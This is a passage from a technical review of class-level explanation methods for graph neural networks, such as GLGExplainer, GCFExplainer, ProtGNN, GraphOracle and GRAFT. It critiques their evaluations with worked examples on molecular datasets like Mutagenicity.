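Azzolin and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs that can contain three motifs (a house, a grid and a wheel). A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of them. GLGExplainer agreed with the GNN on 96% of test graphs, and its formula differed from the true rule only by putting graphs with all three motifs in class 1. The GNN had made the same mistake on every such graph in the training data, so the formula described the GNN correctly where the dataset's rule would not have.

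On Mutagenicity, GLGExplainer used two concepts, "nitro group" and "other". The resulting rule is that a molecule is mutagenic if and only if it has a nitro group, and GLGExplainer's predictions matched the GNN's on 81% of test molecules. Amino groups don't appear in the rule. With only two concepts, they had to go into "other", but allowing four, six or eight concepts didn't noticeably improve the match with the GNN.

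The discovery of the nitro group was also not fully independent of known chemistry. For Mutagenicity, Azzolin and colleagues chose the threshold in step 1 that best recovered the accepted motifs, so those motifs influenced which pieces were clustered.

For the other datasets, they sorted each graph's edge weights and cut at the first drop of at least 40%, so a small change in PGExplainer's weights can change the pieces a lot. If the weights are 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.50, the cut comes after the third edge. If the fourth weight rises to 0.55, the drop is only 39%, so the fourth edge stays in and the cut moves further down the list.

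GLGExplainer takes instance explanations as input, so it can inherit this instability. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of those explanations affects how well the formula matches the GNN. But clustering may remove some of the variation. If PGExplainer marks two of a nitro group's bonds in one run and all three in the next, both pieces may still be assigned to the "nitro" prototype, and the rule stays the same. If it marks a ring instead, the molecule's list of concepts changes. Agreement with the GNN on Mutagenicity varied by only about one percentage point over five random seeds, but the formulas could still have differed between seeds.

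### Explanation views

An *explanation view* has two levels. The lower level contains explanatory subgraphs for the graphs of a class, and the upper level summarizes them with a few small patterns that together cover their nodes. The name comes from databases, where a view is a derived table that users can query. A chemist could, for example, query an explanation view for all the explanations that contain a nitrogen–oxygen bond. Khan, Ke and Wu (2025), in *Graph Data Management and Graph Machine Learning*, list views among the ways data management can make GNN explanations easier to use.

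The patterns in a view summarise instance explanations, so they depend on those explanations even when the method computes them itself. If the lower-level subgraphs change, the patterns may have to change too. Covering the subgraphs is a weaker requirement than distinguishing between classes. A carbon–carbon bond covers every node of a carbon ring, but it doesn't explain why a molecule is mutagenic.

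### Prototypes and concepts from inside the GNN

*PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) summarises many graphs without using instance explanations. It divides the embeddings of the graphs in a class into clusters, two by default. It then searches the three graphs nearest the centre of each cluster for a common subgraph, called a prototype.

To find matching nodes, PAGE takes one node from each graph and multiplies their vectors coordinate by coordinate:

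$$s(\mathbf v_1,\mathbf v_2,\mathbf v_3)=\sum_j v_{1j}\,v_{2j}\,v_{3j}$$

For the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 1), the score is $2+2=4$. After normalising the scores, PAGE starts from a high-scoring triple and extends it through the nodes' neighbours to get one subgraph in each of the three graphs. It runs this search from five starting points and keeps the subgraph with the highest class probability.

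If coordinates can be negative, the product can give mismatched vectors a higher score than identical ones. For example, three one-coordinate vectors of −1 score −1, while −1, −1 and 1 score +1. A GNN whose last layer outputs only non-negative numbers avoids this sign problem.

PAGE's prototypes are parts of real graphs, so the objection to generated prototypes doesn't apply to them. Its clusters also let it find more than one pattern in a class. On an artificial dataset where some graphs had one house and others had two, PAGE returned a prototype for each kind. On Mutagenicity, its prototypes contained carbon rings and nitro groups, and their overlap with the accepted explanation was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for XGNN.

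Shin and colleagues also measured consistency as the standard deviation of the outputs that GNNs of different sizes gave for the same prototype. The outputs varied less for PAGE's prototypes than for XGNN's on five of six datasets. They varied less for XGNN's on the sixth, a graph version of handwritten digits, but only because XGNN's explanations failed on nearly all the GNNs, which gave its prototypes a probability close to zero.

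A prototype that comes from three graphs may not apply to the rest of its cluster, let alone the class, and none of these measures counts how many graphs contain it. PAGE also assumes that the user knows how many patterns each class has, but for a real GNN, the explanation should reveal that number.

The neuron analysis by Xuanyuan and colleagues examines individual neurons inside the network, where a neuron is one coordinate of the node vectors. For each neuron, the method searches for a logical description of the nodes that activate it. It combines simple properties, such as "is nitrogen" or "is next to oxygen", and keeps the combination that best overlaps with the active nodes. The explanation of a class is the set of neurons whose weights count towards that class, each with its description.

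In a GNN trained on MUTAG, one neuron responded to carbon rings, another to nitro groups, and a third to everything that was neither. At least three neurons roughly detected nitro groups. This method needs no instance explanations, and the final layer's weights show directly how much each neuron contributes. But neurons with similar descriptions can have opposite roles. In a GNN that distinguishes action from romance films, a neuron for actors with at most seven connections counted towards action, and one for actors with at most five counted towards romance.

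### A few counterfactuals for the whole class

A class-level explanation can also describe what would take graphs out of the class. *GCFExplainer*, by Huang, Kosan and colleagues (2023), in *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, selects a small set $\mathcal H$ of graphs with the opposite prediction so that as many graphs as possible in the original class are close to one of them:

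$$\text{coverage}(\mathcal H)=\frac{|\{G\in C:\min_{H\in\mathcal H}d(G,H)\le\theta\}|}{|C|}$$

The distance $d$ is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other, divided by the total number of nodes and edges in both. An edit adds or removes a node or an edge, or changes a node's type. A graph is therefore covered if it is close to one of the chosen graphs, whether or not it contains a particular pattern.

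Whether removing the nitro group keeps a molecule within the usual distance threshold of $\theta=0.1$ depends on the molecule's size. In our nine-atom molecule, the removal takes six edits (three atoms and three bonds), so the distance is $6/(18+12)=0.20$, which is above the threshold. In an average Mutagenicity molecule, with about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, the same six edits give a distance of $6/(61+55)\approx0.05$.

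Finding the best set is NP-hard, so GCFExplainer explores the possible graphs with a random walk that makes one edit per step. The walk favours graphs with high coverage and a high probability of the opposite class. It also favours graphs it has visited before, so it keeps returning to a few good candidates in each area. At each step, it has a 10% chance of jumping back to one of the original graphs, preferably one that few candidates cover. After 50,000 steps, a greedy procedure picks the graphs that add the most coverage.

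Huang and colleagues compared this with running a local counterfactual explainer on every graph and applying the same greedy selection to the results. They also compared it with selecting real graphs from the opposite class. The table gives the coverage of ten graphs.

| Dataset | Real graphs | CF² | RCExplainer | GCFExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 16.5% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 27.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 29.0% | 30.4% | 32.0% | 37.1% |
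| AIDS | 0.4% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
| Proteins | 8.5% | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.9% |

The paper reports a 46.9% relative gain in coverage over RCExplainer, averaged across the four datasets. The average gain is 6.4 percentage points, and even on Mutagenicity ten counterfactuals leave 63% of the class uncovered. Part of the gain may come from the kinds of edit allowed, since RCExplainer and CF² only delete edges.

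The baselines that use RCExplainer and CF² depend on explanations of individual graphs, but GCFExplainer doesn't. In one example from the AIDS dataset, four similar molecules each had a local counterfactual two edits away, but the edits were in different places, and none of the resulting graphs was close to the other molecules. GCFExplainer found one graph within four edits of all four molecules. That graph contained an aldehyde group, while the original molecules were ketones or ethers. This difference suggests a general change that a chemist could try.

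### One change for many graphs

The reader of a GCFExplainer result still has to work out what change turns an input graph into the counterfactual, and that change may differ for every graph near the same counterfactual. In *COMRECGC*, Fournier and Medya (2025) define a *recourse* as a change that turns an unwanted prediction into a wanted one, and they search for *common recourses*, which work for many graphs.

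Changes in different graphs are hard to compare because the graphs have different nodes. ComRecGC therefore uses an embedding $z$ in which the distance between two graphs approximates their edit distance. It represents the change from $G$ to a counterfactual $H$ as the arrow from $z(G)$ to $z(H)$. Two changes count as common if both arrows are within $\Delta=0.02$ of the same central arrow.

ComRecGC runs several random walks in parallel, each starting from a different graph. At each step, one walk moves towards a counterfactual, and each of the others makes the available edit that best matches that walk's overall change. ComRecGC then clusters the changes that turn graphs into their counterfactuals and greedily picks the clusters that cover the most graphs. It generates counterfactuals for individual graphs during the search instead of taking instance explanations from another explainer.

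In the paper's example, two mutagenic molecules both become non-mutagenic when they lose a nitro group. With 100 common recourses, ComRecGC covered 52% of the unwanted graphs in Mutagenicity, compared with 21% for changes that the same clustering extracted from GCFExplainer's counterfactuals. Fournier and Medya note that this is expected because only ComRecGC optimises for common changes.

A comparison of ten recourses with ten of GCFExplainer's counterfactual graphs was much closer: 39.4% against 37.1% on Mutagenicity, 15.2% against 14.7% on AIDS, and 26.1% against 27.9% on NCI1. ComRecGC led clearly on Proteins, with 18.0% against 10.9%. But its experiments on Proteins used a looser threshold of $\theta=0.15$, and the 10.9% is the same as GCFExplainer's original result at 0.1, so the comparison may not be fair.

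Very small changes can also count as common even when they affect completely different parts of the molecules. Deleting two bonds from an average Mutagenicity molecule is a change of about $2/(61+59)\approx0.017$. If the embedding reproduces these distances, every arrow that short is within 0.02 of an arrow of length zero, so any two such changes count as common. Removing a nitro group is a larger change and avoids this problem, but some of the reported coverage could come from small edits with nothing in common. Fournier and Medya note that common recourses are easier to find among small changes. They don't check whether the edited molecules are chemically possible.

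### Prototypes that the GNN learns during training

All these methods explain a GNN that someone has already trained. *ProtGNN*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead makes the class-level explanation part of the network. It learns several prototype vectors for each class and compares the embedding $h$ of every input graph with each prototype $p$:

$$\text{sim}(p,h)=\log\frac{\|p-h\|^2+1}{\|p-h\|^2+\epsilon}$$

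With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 0.11 at a distance of 3. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. Training pulls each graph towards a prototype of its own class and away from those of other classes. ProtGNN also periodically moves each prototype to the embedding of the nearest subgraph from a training graph of its class, so that a user can view the prototype as part of a real molecule.

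This gives a kind of faithfulness that the other methods lack, since the prediction depends on the graph only through its similarity to the prototypes. But the similarity is between embeddings, so nitro and amino molecules may both match a prototype without sharing a pattern, as can happen with a decision region. Azzolin and colleagues also point out that these networks aren't meant to explain an existing GNN. A chemist would have to replace the old GNN with a new one, as with XGNNCert.

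ProtGNN doesn't take instance explanations as input. *PGIB*, which Seo, Kim and Park introduced in 2023, comes closer to doing so. It first extracts a subgraph from the input, under a penalty that limits how much information the subgraph can carry, and compares only this subgraph with the prototypes. The subgraph is an instance-level explanation. If a small edit to a molecule changes the subgraph, its similarities to the prototypes can also change, and the molecule may match a different prototype. The prototypes stay fixed after training, so a small edit can change how the class description applies to a particular molecule without changing the description itself.

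## Do existing class-level explanations hold across the class?

ProtGNN and PGIB learn prototypes for each class, but the papers that introduced them evaluated the explanations only on single graphs. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such prototypes drive the predictions across a whole test set. They compared ProtGNN and PGIB with their new self-interpretable GNN, GraphOracle.

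### How GraphOracle ranks patterns

GraphOracle first collects a pool of small subgraphs from the data. It takes short random walks from the nodes with the most neighbours, and each walk adds its visited nodes, with the edges between them, to the pool. The GNN then embeds the whole graphs and the pooled subgraphs in the same space. The *dependence* of a graph $G$ on a subgraph $S$ is

$$\psi(G,S)=\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\|z_G-z_S\|^2\Big)$$

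where $z_G$ and $z_S$ are the two embeddings. It equals 1 if they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. Each graph becomes a list of these values, one per subgraph, and fully connected layers turn the list into class scores. A further loss term pushes the network to assign each subgraph clearly to one class. The last layer's weights then rank the subgraphs for each class, and the top ones are the class-level explanation.

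Suppose the pool has three subgraphs, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 3 from our nitro molecule. The dependences are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.01. With a single layer and weights for "mutagenic" of 3, 0.2 and −1, the "mutagenic" score is about 2.76, and nearly all of it comes from the nearest subgraph. If "harmless" has a score of 0, this gives a probability of 0.94 for "mutagenic".

GraphOracle mostly uses two layers, though, which makes the weights harder to interpret. The lower layer mixes all the dependences, so a weight in the last layer applies to a mixture rather than to one subgraph. Liu and colleagues still interpret it as the importance of one subgraph, but nothing in their formulas supports this.

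The dependence also doesn't show whether the graph contains the subgraph, because the embedding of a small pattern can be far from the embeddings of larger graphs that contain it, as with GIN-Graph's motifs.

### Masking the top patterns

The test masks entries in the list of dependences and leaves the graph unchanged. Liu and colleagues compute Fidelity+ by masking the top patterns and Fidelity− by masking all the others, using the probability of the true class. They subtract Fidelity− from Fidelity+, so higher is better. In the three-subgraph example, masking the nearest subgraph lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.53, and keeping only that subgraph leaves it at 0.93, which gives a score of about 41 percentage points.

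For ProtGNN and PGIB, the test masks prototypes instead. The table gives scores in percentage points, averaged over five runs, with the "top" patterns defined as either the top half or the top quarter. BACE contains molecules that may inhibit an enzyme, BA-LRP contains artificial graphs grown by two different rules, and HIN contains networks of face-to-face contacts among hospital staff and patients.

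| Dataset | ProtGNN, half | ProtGNN, quarter | PGIB, half | PGIB, quarter | GraphOracle, half | GraphOracle, quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.5 | −3.6 | −21.9 | −21.2 | 32.7 | 32.2 |
| Mutagenicity | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10.2 | −12.7 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| BACE | 4.3 | −8.2 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 26.2 | 25.7 |
| BA-2Motifs | −4.6 | −10.5 | −1.3 | −2.6 | 26.5 | 12.6 |
| BA-LRP | 0.0 | 0.0 | −44.0 | −43.9 | 29.6 | 13.3 |
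| HIN | −0.2 | −0.5 | −31.1 | −31.4 | 26.7 | 14.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of ProtGNN and PGIB fail as class-level explanations. The separate scores suggest that the two fail for different reasons.

On MUTAG, masking the top half of PGIB's prototypes changed the probability by less than half a point, so those prototypes hardly mattered. Keeping only the top half, or only the top quarter, lowered the probability by 21.5 points. Liu and colleagues explain that PGIB combines the prototype information with an embedding of a subgraph from the input, and that its predictions rely mostly on the subgraph embedding. If so, the large negative scores would come from losing that subgraph, and PGIB's class-level description would have little effect on its predictions. The test doesn't show that the description is misleading, although a score of −21 makes it look that way.

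ProtGNN's scores on Mutagenicity are close to zero for both kinds of masking. Its predictions barely changed when either the top half of the prototypes or the other half was masked, so the prototypes seem to be redundant. The difference between the two scores can't distinguish redundant prototypes from useless ones.

GraphOracle's result on MUTAG is strong by its own standard. Removing the top quarter of the subgraphs lowered performance by 32 points, while removing the other three quarters lowered it by 0.2. So the ranking does find the features that GraphOracle uses, whatever the last layer's weights mean. But Liu and colleagues' MUTAG illustration has 100 subgraphs in its pool, so the top quarter contains 25, which is a lot for a chemist to read as one explanation.

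The comparison also favours GraphOracle in several ways:

- Liu and colleagues designed the test around features that GraphOracle has by construction.
- They searched over GraphOracle's settings for each dataset but ran ProtGNN and PGIB mostly with the published defaults.
- PGIB classified only 54% of the BA-2Motifs test graphs correctly, where guessing gives about 50%. A network that hasn't learned the task has no class pattern to find, so its score there is no evidence against prototypes.

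More importantly, no one tested the effect of deleting a nitro group from a molecule. Liu and colleagues left out methods that explain an already trained GNN, because finding a pattern inside each graph is NP-hard. The problem is NP-hard when patterns can be any size, but small patterns are feasible to find. A three-atom pattern can fit into an 18-atom molecule in at most $18\times17\times16=4{,}896$ ways, which a computer can check almost instantly. Coverage, false matches and the effects of removing or adding a pattern could therefore all have been measured.

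### Comparing pictures

XGNN and GLGExplainer appear only in a visual comparison, in which Liu and colleagues looked at each method's top pattern for each class in MUTAG. GraphOracle's top patterns were the nitro group for the mutagenic class and a carbon chain without a nitro group for the harmless class, whereas PGIB associated the nitro group with the harmless class.

In a comparison of the top four patterns on BA-2Motifs, GraphOracle's included the cycle for one class and the house for the other. PGIB found the cycle but not the house, and ProtGNN found a house with irrelevant nodes attached. XGNN and GLGExplainer found neither motif.

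Liu and colleagues attribute GLGExplainer's failure largely to its reliance on instance explanations. This is plausible, but XGNN takes no instance explanations and failed on the same dataset, so a method can fail there for other reasons. Liu and colleagues also generated the instance explanations themselves and allowed GLGExplainer only as many concepts as there are classes. Giving it the correct motifs as input would have directly tested whether the instance explanations were largely responsible.

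Yu and Gao (2025), in *MAGE*, attribute XGNN's failures on molecules to its atom-by-atom construction, which often misses valid structures such as rings. GNNInterpreter often misses these structures too, and they attribute this to its use of average embeddings. MAGE instead builds molecules from whole motifs.

A method that returned "triangle" for the house class would have failed Liu and colleagues' visual test even if the network did use triangles to recognize that class.

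### Three assumptions behind class-level explanations

*GNNAnatomy* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) obtained exactly that answer. It counts how often each of the 29 possible connected shapes with three to five nodes, called *graphlets*, occurs in a graph. It then trains a single linear layer to predict the GNN's output probabilities from these frequencies. The explanation of a class is the graphlet that contributes most to the class score on average across the graphs in the class, along with other graphlets whose frequencies rise and fall with it.

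For BA-2Motifs, the method returned a triangle for the house class and a five-node cycle for the other. Because the base graphs have no cycles, the triangle appears in every house-class graph in the dataset and in no others. But Lu and colleagues warn that the GNN might label any new graph containing a triangle as "house".

A house is a five-node cycle with an extra edge, so under the simple definition of coverage, the cycle would match every graph in both classes. The correct description of the cycle class is a cycle without that edge, but a pattern that only lists edges can't express this.

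Lu and colleagues use GNNAnatomy to challenge three assumptions in earlier work.

XGNN and GNNInterpreter search for graphs with the highest class probability, on the assumption that such graphs represent the class. Lu and colleagues object that a GNN is less confident about graphs whose patterns it has only partly learned, so a search for maximal confidence will miss them. Their method, GNNAnatomy, fits the GNN's probabilities on all graphs, including the uncertain ones. *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that explanations with high class scores may be pathological or may miss some of the motifs that the GNN recognises. It proposes measuring how much of a class's region in the embedding space a set of explanations covers, and proves a bound on the risk that the set is insufficient. Because this coverage is measured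 in the embedding space, a pattern can cover a molecule that doesn't contain it.

A single pattern may not describe a whole class. The best evidence for this comes from Reddit-Binary, a set of 2,000 discussion threads that are either question-and-answer sessions or open discussions. GNNAnatomy's pattern for open discussions was a star with an extra branch. In a plot of the data, Lu and colleagues found one group of discussions with many branches and another in which most users connect to a few central ones. The branching pattern describes the first group, and they infer that the GNN must use something else for the second.

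On MUTAG, GNNAnatomy identified a six-atom ring together with the shape of a nitro or amino group to explain the mutagenic class. Many harmless molecules also have these structures, and the main difference is that mutagenic molecules have more of them. Because the explanation alone could suggest that harmless molecules lack these structures, Lu and colleagues let users inspect the original graphs next to it. The pattern has many false matches when used as a rule for the class, and a better rule would count occurrences instead of checking for one.

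The MUTAG result is weaker than it looks. Lu and colleagues gave every atom the same features, so their GNN couldn't distinguish nitrogen from carbon. It could detect an atom with two small branches, but readers have to infer that this is a nitro group. The researchers also added the six-atom ring to the list of graphlets because chemists already knew it mattered.

The comparison with XGNN and GNNInterpreter has a similar problem. Lu and colleagues took those methods' explanations from the original papers, which explained other networks, so the explanations may differ partly because the GNNs do. A linear layer learns which graphlet frequencies predict the GNN's output, so a graphlet may only accompany what the GNN uses, like the fused rings in the earlier table. The graphlets still need a removal test to check whether the GNN uses them.

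### Class-level rankings from different runs

A class-level explanation can also change when someone trains the GNN again. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, measured this for explanations that rank input features, such as the words in a scientific paper, for each class of nodes. GRAFT works in three main steps:

1. It picks ten nodes from the class whose embeddings are as far apart as possible, starting with the one nearest the class average.
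2. For each node, it raises the features gradually from zero to their real values and adds up the gradients along the way. This gives every feature a share of the change in the class score.
3. It averages the absolute shares over the ten nodes and keeps the top 20 features.

A language model can then turn the list into a sentence, but the measurements use the list itself.

Sahoo and Mishra trained four architectures on 13 datasets with five random seeds each. The seed also determined the data split. For a graph convolutional network (GCN) on Cora, a citation network, the average Jaccard similarity between the top-20 lists was 0.90, so two runs typically shared about 19 features. For a graph attention network (GAT) on CiteSeer, it was 0.11, or about four shared features. That is far better than chance, since two random lists from CiteSeer's 3,703 features would usually share none. But users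 would still get very different descriptions of the same class from two runs.

Most values were low, and only 5 of the 52 combinations of dataset and architecture reached 0.5. As in the earlier tests on retrained GNNs, some of the low values may be correct, because networks trained from different seeds can rely on different words.

High stability doesn't always mean that the features are enough to classify nodes accurately, either. The most stable combination was GIN, a GNN that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours, on the Squirrel dataset, with a perfect similarity of 1.00. Given only those 20 features, the network scored 0.20 on a task with five classes, which is what it would get by putting every node in the same class. GIN on the Photo dataset had a stability of 0.95 and scored 0.13 with eight classes, again about chance.

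Even the figure for Cora is a bit suspicious. An appendix to the paper gives 1.00 instead of 0.90 for the same method and network, and the score with ten features had a standard deviation of 0.000 over the five seeds. Five separately trained GNNs would rarely agree so closely, so the runs may not have been fully independent.

A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on whether the description holds across the class. Sahoo and Mishra kept the trained GCN fixed and replaced GRAFT's ten nodes with ten random nodes from the class, five times over:

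| Dataset | Jaccard similarity between random draws | Features shared, out of 20 | Score with GRAFT's nodes | Average score with random nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.19 | about 6 | 0.756 | 0.776 |
| CiteSeer | 0.12 | about 4 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| Wisconsin | 0.43 | about 12 | 0.272 | 0.320 |

The scores measure how well the GNN classifies nodes from the top features alone. Ten different members of a class produced a largely different list that worked at least as well. GRAFT's rule for choosing nodes always picks the same ten from a given network, so its list is reproducible, which Sahoo and Mishra present as its main advantage over random selection. But a fixed choice of nodes hides the variation within the class without removing it. A reader who takes the 20 words as the features of the whole class would be wrong about many of its members.

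GRAFT does better at finding a single dominant feature. Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of all other nodes, then retrained the GNN. GRAFT ranked the feature in the top three for that class in all 11 tests, and first in nine. In most tests, the feature also appeared on the lists for several other classes, so the lists are better evidence that the GNN uses the feature than of which class it uses the feature for.

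### Changing the learned patterns

Another way to test prototypes is to damage them and see whether anything happens. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, include this in AIM, a set of ten measures. Seven concern accuracy against known motifs and the quality of instance explanations, including robustness to noise and consistency between runs. The other three are specific to class-level explanations:

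- **Node correctness** replaces each node's features in the learned patterns with probability 0.5 and compares the instance explanations before and after.
- **Edge correctness** does the same with the patterns' edges, adding or removing each possible edge with probability 0.5.
- **Redundancy** is the correlation between different patterns' similarity scores across the dataset.

Proszewska and Siddharth tested whether predictions depend on the patterns in ProtGNN and two *graph kernel networks*, which compare each node's surroundings with small learned graphs. These graphs describe the whole model and needn't belong to one class. If predictions depend on the patterns, scrambling them should change which part of a molecule the explanation marks. Scrambling often changed the instance explanations little, and many patterns were redundant. All three networks also had low run-to-run consistency,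 especially on real data.

For ProtGNN, this agrees with the masking test, in which either half of the prototypes was enough on Mutagenicity. The two tests use different interventions, which makes the agreement more convincing. But the correctness measures don't show whether the prototypes or the instance explainer is at fault. An instance explainer that marks the carbon ring regardless of the network would also give the same result after the scrambling, even if the prototypes determined every prediction. Checking how often the predictions themselves change would distinguish the two cases.

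The redundancy measure seems to contain an error. As printed, it sums the correlations over the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of patterns but divides by $m(m-1)$, so identical patterns would score 0.5 instead of 1. If the code uses the same formula, the redundancy scores are half what they should be.

Proszewska and Siddharth used the results to design XGKN, a graph kernel network that normalises its features and scores to encourage more varied patterns. They report that its class-level and instance explanations agree better than those of earlier kernel networks. None of the ten measures counts how many graphs of a class contain a pattern, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the patterns cover the class.

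### The smallest explanation can have zero faithfulness

Many explainers look for the smallest subgraph that preserves the prediction. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, call such a subgraph a *trivial explanation*. They prove that GSAT and similar self-interpretable GNNs are trained towards exactly such explanations, assuming the network is always right and either keeps or drops each edge completely. They expect the same to apply to GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

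Consider a classifier that answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and give it a triangle. Any single edge, with its two nodes, is a trivial explanation, because the edge alone gets a "yes" and nothing smaller does. Azzolin and colleagues define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of two scores:

$$\text{Suf}=e^{-a},\qquad \text{Nec}=1-e^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the share of changes outside the explanation that alter the prediction, and $b$ is the share of changes to the explanation that do. Changing the other two edges never alters the prediction while the chosen edge remains, so $a=0$ and sufficiency is 1. Deleting the chosen edge doesn't alter it either, because two edges are left, so $b=0$, necessity is 0, and the harmonic mean is 0.

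The same happens in the earlier example of a molecule with two nitro groups, where the smallest explanation is one group and removing it changes nothing. To score above zero, the explanation has to include part of both groups.

A score of zero seems harsh for a subgraph that guarantees the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept that the alternative also has drawbacks, since the most faithful explanation in the triangle example is the whole graph. They also show that for tasks where the label depends on the presence of a motif, a trivial explanation at least guarantees the prediction, no matter what is added from the rest of the graph.

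A class-level test can avoid the problem by deleting *every* occurrence of the pattern. A molecule with two nitro groups then loses both, and the prediction changes. "Nitro group" can therefore explain the class faithfully even though one nitro group does not faithfully explain that molecule.

The problem is worse when the label depends on more than the presence of a motif. Another classifier might answer "yes" only if every node has at least one edge. Its trivial explanations for a triangle are again the single edges. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the two classifiers have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so pooling the explanations over all those graphs can't distinguish them either. But adding an unconnected node to the triangle makes the classifiers disagree. The one that requires only an edge somewhere in the graph still answers "yes", while the one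 that requires an edge at every node answers "no".

For both classifiers, "contains an edge" would be a class-level explanation that covers essentially the whole class. Its false matches would distinguish the two classifiers, because the triangle with the extra node contains an edge but the stricter classifier rejects it. A method that summarises only the explanations of graphs inside the class never includes such a graph.

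Self-interpretable GNNs can fail even more badly. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these networks can reach the lowest possible true risk, the expected loss that training tries to reduce, while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. Better training on the usual objective wouldn't remove such explanations, nor would clustering them into a description of the class.

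## Does a stable explanation of one graph carry over to its class?

An explainer might mark the nitro group in one mutagenic molecule and still mark it after hundreds of small changes to the rest of the molecule. A chemist might then conclude that the GNN relies on nitro groups in mutagenic molecules generally. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* suggested that more robust explanations would also be more general, but no paper seems to work out the argument. The derivations and invented cases below are therefore new, and the papers cited with them supply only definitions and measurements.

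### Why it might carry over

An explanation can reflect a pattern the GNN uses to classify many graphs, or an accident of one graph, such as a stray edge that happens to raise the class probability. Small changes to the graph disturb such accidents, so an explanation that stays the same through hundreds of changes must depend on something all the altered copies share. The GNN also assigns these copies to the class, so in a sense the chemist has already checked the explanation on hundreds of the class's members.

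Decision regions also support this argument, because RCExplainer trains on boundaries that apply to many graphs. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* requires explanations to be "generally valid for a large set of similar graph instances". In the earlier worked example, one region held 194 of 200 mutagenic molecules, so an explanation derived from its boundaries would be based on a rule that the GNN applies to 97% of the class. This may also be why RCExplainer performs well under noise.

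Both arguments have a gap. The first works only if an explanation that survives small changes to one graph also holds for graphs very different from it. The second works only if graphs that share a rule also share a subgraph.

### A few edits away is not the whole class

The definition of stability that Agarwal and colleagues use concerns one input and a slightly perturbed copy of it, whose explanations may differ by at most $\delta$. Getting from one molecule to another member of its class takes a chain of edits $G_0, G_1, \dots, G_n$. If every graph in the chain keeps the same predicted class and every edit changes the explanation by at most $\delta$, the triangle inequality gives

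$$D\big(E(G_0),E(G_n)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\big(E(G_{i-1}),E(G_i)\big)\;\le\;n\delta$$

An explainer that replaces at most one edge of a ten-edge explanation per edit is fairly stable by the standards of this field. For such an explainer, the table gives the number of original edges that must remain after $n$ edits, and the average number that remain if every edit replaces one of the ten at random.

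| Edits | Certain to remain | Remaining on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.05 |

Real molecules are often more than 12 edits apart. Huang and colleagues picked ten real molecules to be close to as many Mutagenicity molecules of the opposite class as possible. Only 29% of those opposite-class molecules were within the distance threshold of at least one of the ten. The threshold is roughly 12 edits for molecules of average size.

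Noise tests usually stay much closer to the original graph. The tests by Proszewska and Siddharth, for example, delete each edge outside the explanation with probability 0.1 and add new edges at a similar rate. For a MUTAG molecule with 20 bonds and a five-edge explanation, that comes to about three edits. The tests leave the explanation untouched, so every altered copy still contains that subgraph. A good score is therefore no evidence about class members that lack the subgraph.

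The bound is only an upper limit, and the real drift may be far smaller. For stability to spread through a class, though, several things would have to be true:

- A chain of edits connects the graphs without leaving the class.
- The changes along the chain add up to little. For half of a ten-edge explanation to be certain to survive 12 edits, at most five of those edits may replace an edge.
- The explainer is stable at every graph along the chain, including graphs that aren't possible molecules and on which the GNN may behave oddly.

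Even when a chain exists, a correct explanation may have to change along it. For example, a chain might start with the nitro molecule, add an amino group, and then remove the nitro group. The GNN may predict "mutagenic" at every step, but the correct explanation is the nitro group at the start and the amino group at the end. These groups share no edges. So if a chain like this connects two motifs in a class, a faithful explainer has to change its explanation completely along the chain, even though the prediction stays the same.

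### Two motifs in one class

Suppose a GNN puts 100 graphs in the same class, 60 because they contain motif A and 40 because they contain motif B. No graph contains both. The explainer marks the right motif every time, and small edits outside the motif never change the explanation.

Every explanation is stable and correct, but motif A covers only 60% of the class and motif B only 40%. Someone who generalises from one randomly chosen graph will get a pattern that covers $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$ of the class on average. The correct class-level explanation is "A or B", and no amount of noise added to a graph with motif A will reveal motif B.

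Looking at more graphs works much better. Seven randomly chosen graphs include both motifs with probability $1-0.6^7-0.4^7\approx97\%$. Rare motifs need larger samples. A 95% chance of finding a motif that accounts for 4% of the class requires about 74 graphs.

The result also depends on how the explanations are pooled. Ying and colleagues proposed extending GNNExplainer's single explanations to a class by choosing a reference node, for example one near the class's average embedding, aligning other nodes' explanations with that node's, and combining them into a prototype. If a majority vote decides which edges the prototype keeps, motif B disappears, because it is in only 40 of the 100 explanations. GLGExplainer's logical formulas can express "A or B". The *GNNInterpreter* paper also allows for several discriminative features per class and proposes generating several graphs for each. A high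 class score for each generated graph would show that A and B are each enough for the prediction, but not how much of the class they cover or whether there is a third motif.

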